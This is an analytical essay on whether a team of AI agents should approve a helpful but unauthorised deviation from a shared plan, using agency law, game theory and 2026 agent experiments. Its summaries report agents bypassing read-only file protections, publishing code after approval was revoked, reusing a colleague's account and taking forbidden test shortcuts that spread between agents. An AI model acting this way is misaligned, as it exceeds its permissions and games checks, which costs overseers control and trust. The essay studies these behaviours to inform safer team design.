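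Other evidence suggests that the model's instructions matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists known faults of model judges, including a tendency to overlook reasoning errors when the final answer is correct. But a model can catch a bad process behind a good result if it is told to look for one. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a model judge checked the procedure in airline customer-service tasks and flagged 32 runs by GPT-5 that had earned full marks for their results. The researchers confirmed violations in 30 of them. In some, the customer had confirmed a cancellation or transfer, but the agent never carried it out. These figures cover only flagged runs, so they don't measure how many violations the judge missed.

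A team can avoid much of the problem by hiding the result from the judge. If the judge sees B's log only up to the moment of the change, it can assess what B knew, whether B checked for a running batch and whether B asked anyone. This is safer than telling the judge to ignore a result it has already seen.

### A deliberate breach that helped

Now suppose B splits the column to save the addresses, and the migration goes well. B's motive and the result are both good, but the change still breaks the plan.

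The games don't settle this case, because a player who defects on purpose in them always means to gain at the partner's expense. In a team, an agent can break the plan on purpose while meaning to help. If A and C judge B by its wish to help, they should treat it like an agent whose tool split the column by accident, but if they judge it by its decision to break the plan, they should treat it like the agent that split the column for its own tests.

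Knowing how B made its decision only partly helps A and C judge it. If B didn't check for a running batch, it was lucky, because the same decision could have crashed A's script. Even if B did check and its decision was technically sound, C had no chance to object or adapt its reports. A and C still have to decide whether a good motive and a good result can replace permission. If they accept that, the next member may see less reason to ask.

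## The case for and against approving a deviation that turned out well

If B's well-meant split works and the migration finishes early, A and C will be pleased and may want to tell B so. They should be careful about what they approve, because they can approve the new format without approving the way B introduced it.

Ratification approves both. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency is an influential summary of American law on agents, meaning people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. It defines ratification as affirming an act that someone else has already done, which then counts "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". If A and C ratify the split, they treat B as having had permission all along.

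| Response | Is the split still a breach? | What it means for the next change |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratification** | No | The rule is the same, but members now have a precedent for not asking |
| **Forgiveness** | Yes, though B escapes the full sanction | Members still have to ask |
| **Praise for the result** | Yes, because A and C have only said that two columns work better | Members still have to ask |
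| **Changing the rule** | Yes, because the new rule applies only from now on | Members may do whatever the new rule allows |

The difference between ratifying an act and forgiving it matters in court. In a case about forged signatures, the California Supreme Court held that a person who ratifies an agent's act also gives up any claim against the agent for it.

### What makes a ratification valid

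The law of agency sets conditions on ratification, and most of them make sense for a team of AI agents too. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the legal scholar responsible for drafting the Restatement, explains that the principal must know all the material facts and must approve something specific. In one of her cases, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim against another driver for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court refused to assume so without further investigation.

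The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, also requires full knowledge and a conscious decision to approve. So A and C would need to know whether B had checked for a running batch and what would have happened if one had started. Until then, they can praise the migration's early finish but can't ratify what B did.

The person who ratifies an act must also have the authority to do so. Under section 2312 of the California Civil Code, a ratification is valid only if the principal could have authorised the act at the time of ratifying it. A member needs the same standing to release another from a commitment. Under the Guam Code Annotated, *18 GCA § 20210*, no one can retroactively validate an unauthorised act to the prejudice of third persons without their consent. If the team follows this rule, A also can't approve the split at C's expense unless C consents.

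Keeping the benefit of an act doesn't always ratify it. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), an agent exceeded its authority by buying property for a principal, who learned this only after selling the property. The court found no ratification, because the principal could no longer undo the purchase. DeMott describes a related exception. If an agent lends the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim the money from the borrower's estate without releasing the agent from liability. A and C can likewise keep the two columns because changing back would take a lot of work, and still hold B accountable for the split.

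Approving one act can also affect the next. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to act that way. DeMott notes that this communication can include knowingly tolerating similar acts before. Similarly, under English and American contract law, a landlord who keeps accepting late rent may lose the right to insist on the due date until the tenant has had fair notice. Many contracts therefore state that accepting one late payment does not waive the right to insist on punctual payment in future. Without such a clause, a team that repeatedly approves changes it didn't ask for may have no grounds for calling the next one a breach.

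### How approval could weaken a plan

DeMott compares the right to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how a deal turns out before deciding whether to accept it. A team that approves only successful deviations uses its right in this way. The argument that this erodes cooperation has four premises:

1. Members foresee how the team will respond to a deviation.
2. The team sees the result but not the odds of success when the member acted.
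3. Approval of successes leads members to act on weaker odds.
4. The others can then rely on the plan less.

### Do members foresee approval?

The first premise may not hold for an agent built on a language model. The agent may start each session with no memory and so never learn what its team approved last time. It also may not work out the team's likely response before it acts.

But an agent doesn't need to remember an approval if it can read about it in the project's files. Some evidence suggests that agents adjust to what those files permit. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a model play the user and the environment from there. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Each of the three models tested got around the protection, or tried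 to, in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When the project's instructions prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions, two of the models stopped doing this completely, and the third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13 sessions.

That shows agents responding to a written rule, which is easier to interpret than a past approval. Experiments where agents see a teammate's violation accepted test the effect of approval more directly.

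Training could have the same effect without any foresight, if it rewards successful deviations often enough. Scoring only the end state can credit unauthorised acts. In a test reported in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), agents wrote code that passed its tests and then published it in all twelve cases where their approval had been revoked, unless the publishing service checked for approval. The first premise is therefore plausible for a team with a shared record or a model trained on results, but weak for a team with neither.

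### What a good result hides

A team that keeps good logs may object that it can tell how risky the deviation was. The log might show that B checked for a running batch, found none, and made the change in two seconds, an hour before the next batch. A and C would then have good reason to think the change was safe.

People often fail to use such information. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. This resembles the outcome bias in the medical cases, except that here good luck protected the manager from criticism.

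Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. Their estimate of the probability of failure had not necessarily changed, but the situation felt safer to them. So B might take a bigger risk next time because its first change went well, even if A and C say nothing. This finding is about people, but a model's written estimate of a risk may also differ from what its actions imply.

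How people interpret the near miss seems to matter. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. So if B changed the format three seconds before a batch started, the log should record that the script nearly crashed as well as that the migration succeeded.

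Organisations can get better at this. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research showing that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the significance of their projects. NASA staff were reporting few near misses when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, after foam debris had struck it at launch. The second premise therefore doesn't hold for every team, but to be an exception, a team needs both good logs and someone to assess the odds from them, preferably before learning how the change turned out.

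### The odds at which a member acts

An invented example shows how approval could lead a member to take bad risks. Suppose a deviation gains the team 10 points if it succeeds and loses it 30 if it fails. Either way, it costs the team another 2 points because the others can rely on the plan less. If p is the probability of success, the team expects

10p − 30(1 − p) − 2 = 40p − 32.

The deviation is worthwhile only if its probability of success, p, is at least 0.8. Suppose the team approves every success and penalises every failure, so the member earns 1 point from a success and loses 1 from a failure. The member's expected score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a selfish member deviates whenever p is at least 0.5.

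At p = 0.6, ten such deviations produce six successes that gain 60 points in total and four failures that lose 120. Lost reliance takes away another 20, so the team ends up 80 points worse off, or 8 per deviation, even though it approves six of the ten.

A larger penalty for failure can correct the member's incentive. If the member gains 1 point from a success and loses F points from a failure, it acts when its probability of success, p, satisfies p − F(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ F/(1 + F). At F = 4 this threshold is 0.8, the same as the team's.

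| Chance of success | Team expects | Member expects if failure costs it 1 | Member expects if failure costs it 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | −12 | 0 | −1.5 |
| **0.6** | −8 | 0.2 | −1 |
| **0.7** | −4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| **0.8** | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **0.9** | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

So approving successes does no harm in this example as long as the team punishes failures severely enough. This is a good objection to the third premise, but it assumes that the member knows its chance of success. If the member overestimates that chance by 0.1, it acts when the true chance is only 0.7, and the team expects to lose 4 points. Raising the penalty to 9 would correct this, because the member would act only when it believed its chance was at least 0.9. If it overestimates by 0.2, no penalty is large enough, because a member whose true chance is just below 0.8 is almost certain it will succeed and hardly expects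 to be penalized.

The team may also be unable to impose a penalty of 4, especially near the end of a session. If the largest possible penalty is 2, the member will act when p is as low as 2/3, where the team expects to lose 5.3 points. The team could instead give less credit for successes, since only the ratio of penalty to reward matters. A reward of 0.25 and a penalty of 1 also give a threshold of 0.8. But the team doesn't control everything the member gains. If B's billing tests pass sooner, B benefits from the split whether or not A and C approve.

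Another objection is that B may care only about the team's total, in which case it would use a threshold of 0.8 without any reward or penalty. Approval could still mislead it, though. If A and C never mention the inconvenience, B may conclude that there was none and leave out the 2 points of lost reliance, which would lower its threshold to 0.75. This shift is much smaller than for a selfish member, so the third premise matters most when members have scores of their own.

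### What the others lose

The fourth premise seems weakest when B's changes usually help, because A and C might then gain more from them than they lose by having to check the format.

Whether teammates keep relying on the plan depends on how much they gain by relying on it and how much they lose if someone changes it. Suppose agent C can write its reports specifically for the agreed format, which gains 4 points if the format stays the same and loses 12 if it changes. C can also write reports that work with any format, with no gain or loss. If there is a 10% chance that a teammate will change the format without asking, C expects to gain 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12 = 2.4 points by relying on the plan. At 30%, it would expect to lose 0.8 points, so it writes the flexible reports, even in sessions where nobody changes the format, and gives up the 2.4 points it used to gain on average. C stops relying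 on the plan once the chance exceeds 25%.

An occasional approved deviation may therefore do little damage, but a few more could make C stop relying on the plan. The simulated agents in SPIRE also earned most when they sometimes defaulted, but each default carried a penalty, so the team tolerated defaults without approving them. The fourth premise is sound where members build directly on each other's work, but much less so where they can easily check or replace it.

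### Why a team may not carry out its threat

A team that intends to penalise deviations may change its mind once one has happened. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies this problem in games where players can talk after someone has broken an agreement.

Suppose A and B play the usual prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and both use grim trigger. Once B has defected, both would rather go back to earning 3 points a round than carry out the threat of permanent defection and earn 1. If B expects A to agree to this, the threat doesn't deter B, because B can take 5 points now and return to 3 in the next round. Pardoning B is reasonable after the defection, but A's willingness to do so makes the defection more likely.

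A is tempted to pardon the defection because the punishment hurts A too. Farrell and Maskin therefore look for punishments that the wronged player would not want to cancel. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation that can arise under it is better for both players than another that can arise under it. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the cooperation before a defection to the punishment after it.

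A penance passes the test. After defecting, B must cooperate for one round while A defects, and then both cooperate again. A earns 5 in the penance round, so it would lose 2 points by letting B off. Two conditions have to hold for B:

- **Defecting must not pay.** B gains and loses the same amounts as against tit-for-tat, so this again requires δ ≥ 2/3.
- **B must be willing to do the penance.** If B refuses for one round, it earns 1 instead of 0 but has to do the penance in the next round, when it could have been earning 3. It accepts if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

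A δ of at least 2/3 therefore meets both conditions. Contrite tit-for-tat produces the same pattern after a defection.

Not every game allows such a penance. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that compete on price, an agreement to share the monopoly profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets nearly a third of it. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's general proofs by making the conditions slightly stricter. The penance in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on that proof, since it can be confirmed directly from the payoffs.

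A pardon is even more tempting when a deviation has turned out well. A and C have no damage to be angry about, and taking away B's editing rights would slow down a project that is going well. They are more likely to insist on something that helps them, such as having B rewrite C's reports for the two columns and take over some of A's remaining checks. C would lose by waiving that help, however well the migration went.

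Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit groups of more than two, because some members might renegotiate without the rest. A might pardon B for a change that helped the migration, even though C has to rewrite its reports as a result. The team should therefore require C's agreement before it waives the penance.

### What a team loses by never approving

A team that never approves an unasked deviation will miss some good ones. In the worked example, a deviation with a 95% chance of success is worth 6 points to the team. A selfish member that gets no credit for success and loses a point for failure won't attempt it.

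Asking first recovers most of this value. It also removes the 2 points of lost reliance, because the others know about the deviation in advance. A deviation then becomes worthwhile at a 75% chance of success instead of 80%. At 95%, the team expects to gain 8 points, minus any harm from the delay. The lost value is therefore serious only when a member can't ask in time.

The law makes an exception for emergencies, in which an agent may do what would normally need permission. According to a Lumen Learning textbook chapter on agency, the circumstances must be unforeseen, contacting the principal must not be feasible, and the act must be reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. B meets only part of this test, because it could still have written to C. It could also have saved the full addresses in a separate table, which would have changed nothing that the others relied on.

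Defenders of initiative are right that plans go out of date. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when the agent should realise that changed circumstances would lead the principal to withdraw consent. But this rule, like joint-intention theory, allows the agent to stop, not to carry out a plan of its own.

A team should also learn from success. Suppose A and C consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for a certain kind of change. After n successes and no failures, they estimate the chance that the next change succeeds as (n + 1)/(n + 2). One success raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still short of the 0.8 that the team needs, and three successes raise it to 0.8. The calculation works only if the changes are similar and the log includes every failed attempt, but it gives the team a reason to relax a rule that members keep breaking without harm.

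Ratification is also useful when the plan was unclear. DeMott points out that many agents who exceed their authority are simply mistaken, and that later approval can settle what an ambiguous authority covered. If the plan banned changes to the "format" and B reasonably took that to mean only removing columns, A and C could accept that reading for what B has already done and write a clearer rule.

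### Recording the breach and changing the plan

In most other cases, the team can get the benefits of ratification without its main drawback by keeping the new format, recording the breach and amending the plan. A and C might write:

> B split the address column at 14:10 without C's permission, which was a breach. B will update C's reports. From 15:00, the agreed format has separate columns for street and city. A member may change the format without permission only if records are losing data, no batch is running, and neither the teammates nor the lead has replied within ten minutes.

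The team keeps the new format, and the next member who finds a fault in it knows exactly what it may do. A member that only thinks its change will probably work can't cite B's case as permission. If A and C had approved the split after the fact, a later member might conclude that good results make up for not asking, a much broader rule than A and C would have written on purpose.

Naming a permitted alternative in advance seems to help agents too. When Santos-Grueiro's publishing service blocked code whose approval had been revoked, in eleven of twelve cases the agents published it to an authorised test site that the instructions had named as a fallback.

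Recording a breach need not lead to a sanction, and A and C can thank B in the same message, though it may still seem petty when everyone is happy with the result. A more serious problem is that B still gets the format it wanted. That is harmless if B only wanted to save the addresses, but if it was selfishly trying to pass its billing tests, it has succeeded and may do the same again. In that case, the work on C's reports has to matter at least as much to B as what it gained by not asking.

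Ratifying an unambiguous deviation can also be fair if A and C would have approved it on the same evidence even if it had failed. In the worked example, the team would approve any deviation with at least an 80% chance of success and penalise any other, whatever the result. A member would then gain nothing by deviating at lower odds and hoping it worked. Few teams will know the odds that precisely, so recording the breach is the safer default.

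### When the plan comes from a human operator

Suppose a human operator, the person the team works for, had told the agents not to change the format. A and C can then forgive B for the trouble it caused them, but they can't ratify the split, because they had no power to permit it. Only the operator, or someone the operator has put in charge of the format, can do that. Even if the operator approves, B may still owe C help with its reports, because C relied on what B had promised.

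The operator also needs to know the facts when approving a deviation. Lim and Neo make the same point about permission given in advance, in their instructions to the model that judged their read-only test. The user has to know that the agent is removing a protection, so "Go ahead and apply it" doesn't authorise an agent to unlock a file if nobody knew at the time that the file was locked.

The audit treats approval given afterwards more strictly than the law does. An agent that acts and then asks for permission gets no credit for asking, and any approval covers only what it does from then on. A correct, well-tested change gets the same score as a botched one if both went equally far beyond the user's instructions and had the same kind of impact. Telling the user about a reversible change can lower the score for exceeding instructions, but not the score for consequences.

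These are Lim and Neo's choices about what to measure, so they aren't evidence that such a rule improves behavior. The difference from the law makes sense, though. Courts must often decide whether a contract or a wrongful act binds the principal, and treating the agent as authorized from the start gives them an answer. An operator deciding how far to trust B needs to know what B does without permission, and later approval doesn't change what B did.

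In one of the audited sessions, an agent repeated a breach while trying to repair it. DeepSeek V4 Pro had used a colleague's account to submit a code change after the user's own account stopped working. The user objected and asked whether the agent could close the submission or should leave it for the user to deal with later. The agent reasoned that only the colleague's account could close it, and used that account again without asking.

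## What other agents do after they see a deviation accepted

If approving a deviation erodes a plan, then after A and C approve B's split, the next member will be more willing to make a change without asking. Several studies from 2026 come close to testing this with language-model agents. In each, researchers count how often an agent breaks a rule after learning that another agent has broken it. Often the agent also sees some sign of how that turned out.

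*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade any shortcut to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report that the test was wrong. Most agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that worked alone broke the rule 7% of the time.

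### One accepted example

In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code from the previous round. The software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise, so it accepted every shortcut that worked and rejected every honest solution. Of the agents whose record showed an accepted shortcut, 94% took a shortcut themselves, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

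That contrast probably overstates the effect. The records in this experiment came from live teammates, and some problems may be more tempting than others. On a tempting problem, teammates would take shortcuts, and so would the next agent, whatever it had read in the record. In a later experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted shortcuts in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents that broke the rule.

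| Model | No accepted shortcut | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17 | 58 | 68 |

In this fairer comparison, one accepted example still raised rule-breaking by 41 to 77 percentage points, and further examples added much less. A team that approves only occasional deviations could therefore still see a large increase in rule-breaking.

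In the first round, when every record was empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of the agents in teams broke the rule by taking the shortcut. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions about the system accepting code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone that read this sentence, 30 of 68 broke the rule, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

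The effect carried over to new work, but mainly while the record of the accepted shortcut was still in the agent's context window. After seeing an accepted shortcut on one problem, 70% of agents broke the rule on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it broke the rule 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted shortcut and 32% of the time if it had not.

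Therefore, replacing C with a fresh copy would probably remove most of an approval's influence, unless the project's files still listed B's split as accepted.

### Permission, method or reward

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as permission, or they may just learn from the record how to get past a test they had failed.

The best evidence that agents treat acceptance as permission comes from experiments that kept the shortcut the same and changed only its recorded status. Agents copied the shortcut far more often when it was marked "accepted" than when it was rejected, unlabelled or had its acceptance reversed. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents could see the same code in both cases, so the drop can't be explained by a difference in what they knew about the method. But the line also said that the teammate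 had been penalized, and some agents may have copied less to avoid a penalty themselves.

Many agents wrote that they were copying the shortcut because the team had accepted it. Vaid recognises that this written reasoning is weaker evidence than the labels, and therefore also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had been trained to detect a statement that breaking the rule was allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having been told that the shortcut was allowed, agents that saw an accepted shortcut scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same shortcut without labels scored 0.35. The labels may have added something, but the margins of error overlap, and most of the increase came from seeing the shortcut at all.

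Other results favour the method as the explanation. Most agents kept copying after the audit line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 shortcuts, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record broke the rule.

Shortcuts also spread without approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent took the shortcut in every round. The share of agents breaking the rule rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. It was 44% among agents with at least one rule-breaking neighbour and 2% among the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A shortcut that nobody has approved may not become a habit, though the networks differed from the earlier experiment in more than their labels.

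An agent that reads "accepted" also learns what the system rewards, and a third possibility is that it pursues the reward while knowing that the rule still stands. The label experiments can't separate this from permission. The sentence about passing code could have worked this way. The same motive could explain another of Vaid's findings, that 14% of agents broke the rule after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. The agents that saw the failures had learned only that honest work did not get through, since no teammate had shown them a shortcut and nobody had permitted one.

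The results suggest that much of the copying comes from seeing the shortcut, and that acceptance adds substantially to it. They don't settle whether agents treat acceptance as permission or as news of a reward. If they treat it as permission, A and C can withdraw that permission by recording B's split as a breach. If they respond to the reward, the record will do little as long as B visibly keeps what it gained.

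### Warnings and corrections

The table shows what reduced rule-breaking in Vaid's experiments, measured by the percentage of agents that took the shortcut. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna unless the table names another model.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **One warning in the team chat** | 76 | 15 |
| **Two warnings in the team chat** | 76 | 3 |
| **Honest agents post warnings in the large networks** | 30 | 12 |
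| **A line says an audit reversed the acceptance** | 96 | 68 |
| **A note admits that the test is faulty** | 95 | 81 |
| **The same note, GPT-4.1** | 86 | 44 |
| **The same note, GPT-5.6 Terra** | 61 | 32 |

The warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule. They worked well only when the shortcut was not already recorded as accepted. After identical warnings, 20% of agents broke the rule when the shortcut was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was recorded as accepted.

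A warning helped when it was posted in the team chat but had little effect in the record. When an honest agent left its objection there, above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still copied the shortcut, compared with 81 without the note. A chat message in which the rule-breaker recommended the shortcut made no difference, perhaps because seeing the code was already enough to persuade the other agents. When GPT-4.1 agents were told that the record was only for information, their rate of copying fell slightly, from 86% to 80%.

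Vaid uses the timing result to explain a Google DeepMind case study of research swarms by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which some agents reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. If Vaid is right, their objections came too late to work by persuasion alone, and the agents would have needed some way to reverse the acceptance. For the database team, this means C's objection to the split is most useful before the log lists the new format as accepted.

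### Models that don't copy

Seeing an accepted shortcut raised rule-breaking in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in both open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the shortcut. When it saw an accepted one, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it was probably able to work out the shortcut.

This doesn't mean that one developer's models are generally safer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order in another coding setting, where the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 copied teammates' violations and GPT-5.5 almost never did. Anyone building a team would have to test its particular models on tasks similar to the team's own.

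### A teammate that admits it or reports it

In Vaid's records, agents saw the shortcut itself. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether agents are also influenced when a teammate only says it broke a rule. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents on the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Every agent had its own programming task, again with a test that no honest solution could pass, and was told in its instructions that it had already failed three times. After all three had run their tests, the scripted member was randomly assigned to announce that it had broken the rule and that everyone did so, to announce that it had left the test failing and explain why, or to stay silent.

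The table gives the percentage of agents that broke the rule.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Rule-breaking teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 78 | 45 | 98 |
| **Qwen3.7-Plus** | 78 | 73 | 90 |
| **Kimi K3** | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
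| **All models** | 63 | 56 | 66 |

The overall differences look small because four of the seven models broke the rule either almost always or never. The other three broke it 80% of the time on average with a silent teammate, 88% with a rule-breaker and 64% with an honest one. DeepSeek accounts for most of both the increase and the decrease, and Kimi agents broke the rule slightly less often after the rule-breaker's message. In a smaller set of teams that mixed models from different developers, the honest message didn't lower rule-breaking.

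The honest teammate may have had the larger effect because rule-breaking was already common and had little room to rise. Ozer and colleagues also suggest that its message gave the agents proof they could not have got otherwise that leaving the test to fail was acceptable in this team. Timing also mattered, because most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken the shortcut before the teammate spoke, and none read its message.

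Among agents that broke the rule, 13.7% defended doing so as normal practice after the rule-breaker's message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. They cited "the team norm" or the team's established practice, and seldom repeated the rule-breaker's claim that everyone did this. Their only evidence of a norm was one member's remark, and nobody in the team had approved anything. If agents can infer a norm from one remark, a log entry in which A and C approve B's split would probably influence them more.

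Only two agents, both running Claude Opus 5.5, objected to the teammate directly, answering it in the chat and urging it to tell its user. But the Claude models told their own users about the deviation in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while no other model did so in more than 20%. In the database team, the human operator might therefore hear about B's split from one of B's teammates before B learns that anyone objected.

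Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside experiments, in which OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in mid-2026 gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson adds that the strength of this influence is unclear, because the agents that met each other were probably already misbehaving.

### Whether the last offender got away with it

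A team may also let a deviation pass without saying anything. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how agents respond to news of what happened to someone else in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant. Their instructions described a state environmental regulation that covered large purchases, and suppliers that met its standard charged nearly twice as much as the rest. In some versions, the employee making the request mentioned that another office had recently placed a similar order. That office had either ignored the regulation and paid a fine, ignored it and saved money without being audited, or complied and passed an audit.

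The table gives the percentage of compliant recommendations, averaged across the twelve models. The columns differ in what the instructions said about fines.

| News of the other office | No fine mentioned | $2,400, audit unlikely | $7,200, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 70 | 45 | 92 |
| **It paid a fine** | 92 | 80 | 94 |
| **It got away with it** | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| **It complied** | 91 | 71 | 98 |

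News of a fine raised compliance most where the stated penalty was weak. News that the other office had complied raised it nearly as much. News that the other office had gone unpunished for not complying lowered compliance in every column. For most models, that fall could be due to chance, since each figure is based on 25 trials or fewer. Okamoto and colleagues found a reliable effect in only two models. But the direction was fairly consistent. With the small fine, compliance fell in ten of the twelve models, rose in one and stayed at zero in one.

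Nobody had judged the other office's purchase, so the lack of consequences didn't mean anyone had approved it. The longer-term danger is what students of organisational accidents call the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) defines this as people coming to regard a practice that violates safety norms as normal because it repeatedly doesn't lead to disaster. Saying nothing about the split therefore doesn't keep A and C from setting a precedent.

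The first row of the table also shows that mentioning a small, unlikely fine lowered average compliance from 70% to 45%. Okamoto and colleagues think the agents began to treat the fine like an exit fee, as a cost to weigh against the savings.

Explicit approval had a larger effect than silence. In another version, the director of procurement had left a note authorising the assistant to use whichever supplier made most sense. When no fine was mentioned, compliance dropped from 70% to 17%. A manager cannot waive a state regulation, so these agents accepted permission from someone who had no authority to give it. However, the note came before the purchase, so it was an attempted release rather than a ratification.

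### How this differs from ratifying B's split

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether team members keep to the next plan after the team has considered a helpful deviation and approved it for stated reasons. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) allowed agents in a simulated town to break a traffic rule only if obeying it would do real harm, the violation was as small as possible and no lawful alternative would work. The agents went back to obeying the rule when the emergency was over. But each agent judged its own case before acting, and nobody approved the violation afterwards. Yehia and colleagues note that research has largely left open whether a violation has lasting effects on trust between agents.

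The existing experiments differ from B's case in at least three ways, and it isn't obvious which way each difference cuts.

The rule came from instructions rather than a plan among equals, and taking a shortcut past a faulty test let no teammate down. B's deviation did let down C, which had written its reports for the single column. Agents might be slower to copy a deviation that plainly harmed a teammate. But A and C can release B from its promises to them, whereas a testing program cannot suspend a user's rule. An agent that takes A and C's approval as permission would therefore be making a much smaller mistake than one that takes the program's acceptance as permission.

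Acceptance was also mostly automatic. In one condition, Vaid changed the record to say that the project lead had accepted the work, but even this gave no reasons. Giving reasons could limit copying. If the log shows that A and C approved the split because records were losing data and no batch was running, a later member can see when its own case is different. The note about the faulty test is mildly encouraging, since it also gave agents a reason not to take an acceptance at face value, and it roughly halved copying in two of the three models. In the third, 81% of agents still copied the shortcut.

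Finally, the violation only produced code that passed a bad test, whereas B's split saved addresses that the team would otherwise have lost. A later member that copied B in the same circumstances might do some good. The erosion argument predicts a broader habit of not asking, but most of these studies measured only whether agents repeated the same kind of violation. The method explanation is also much weaker here, because every agent on the team already knows how to split a column. They could still learn from B's example that nobody minded. The part of Vaid's effect most likely to carry over is therefore the part that came from the label, which A and C control.

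A direct test would not be hard to build. A team of agents could agree on a database format, and a scripted member could then break the agreement in a way that saves data. In some teams, the others would approve the change afterward and give reasons. In other teams, they would record it as a breach, keep the new format and amend the plan. In the rest, they would say nothing. The researchers would then give another member a good reason to change something else and count how often it asked first. They would also need to count how often the remaining members still wrote their code to fit the agreed format. The harm described in the erosion argument is that members stop relying on the plan, and none of these studies measured that.
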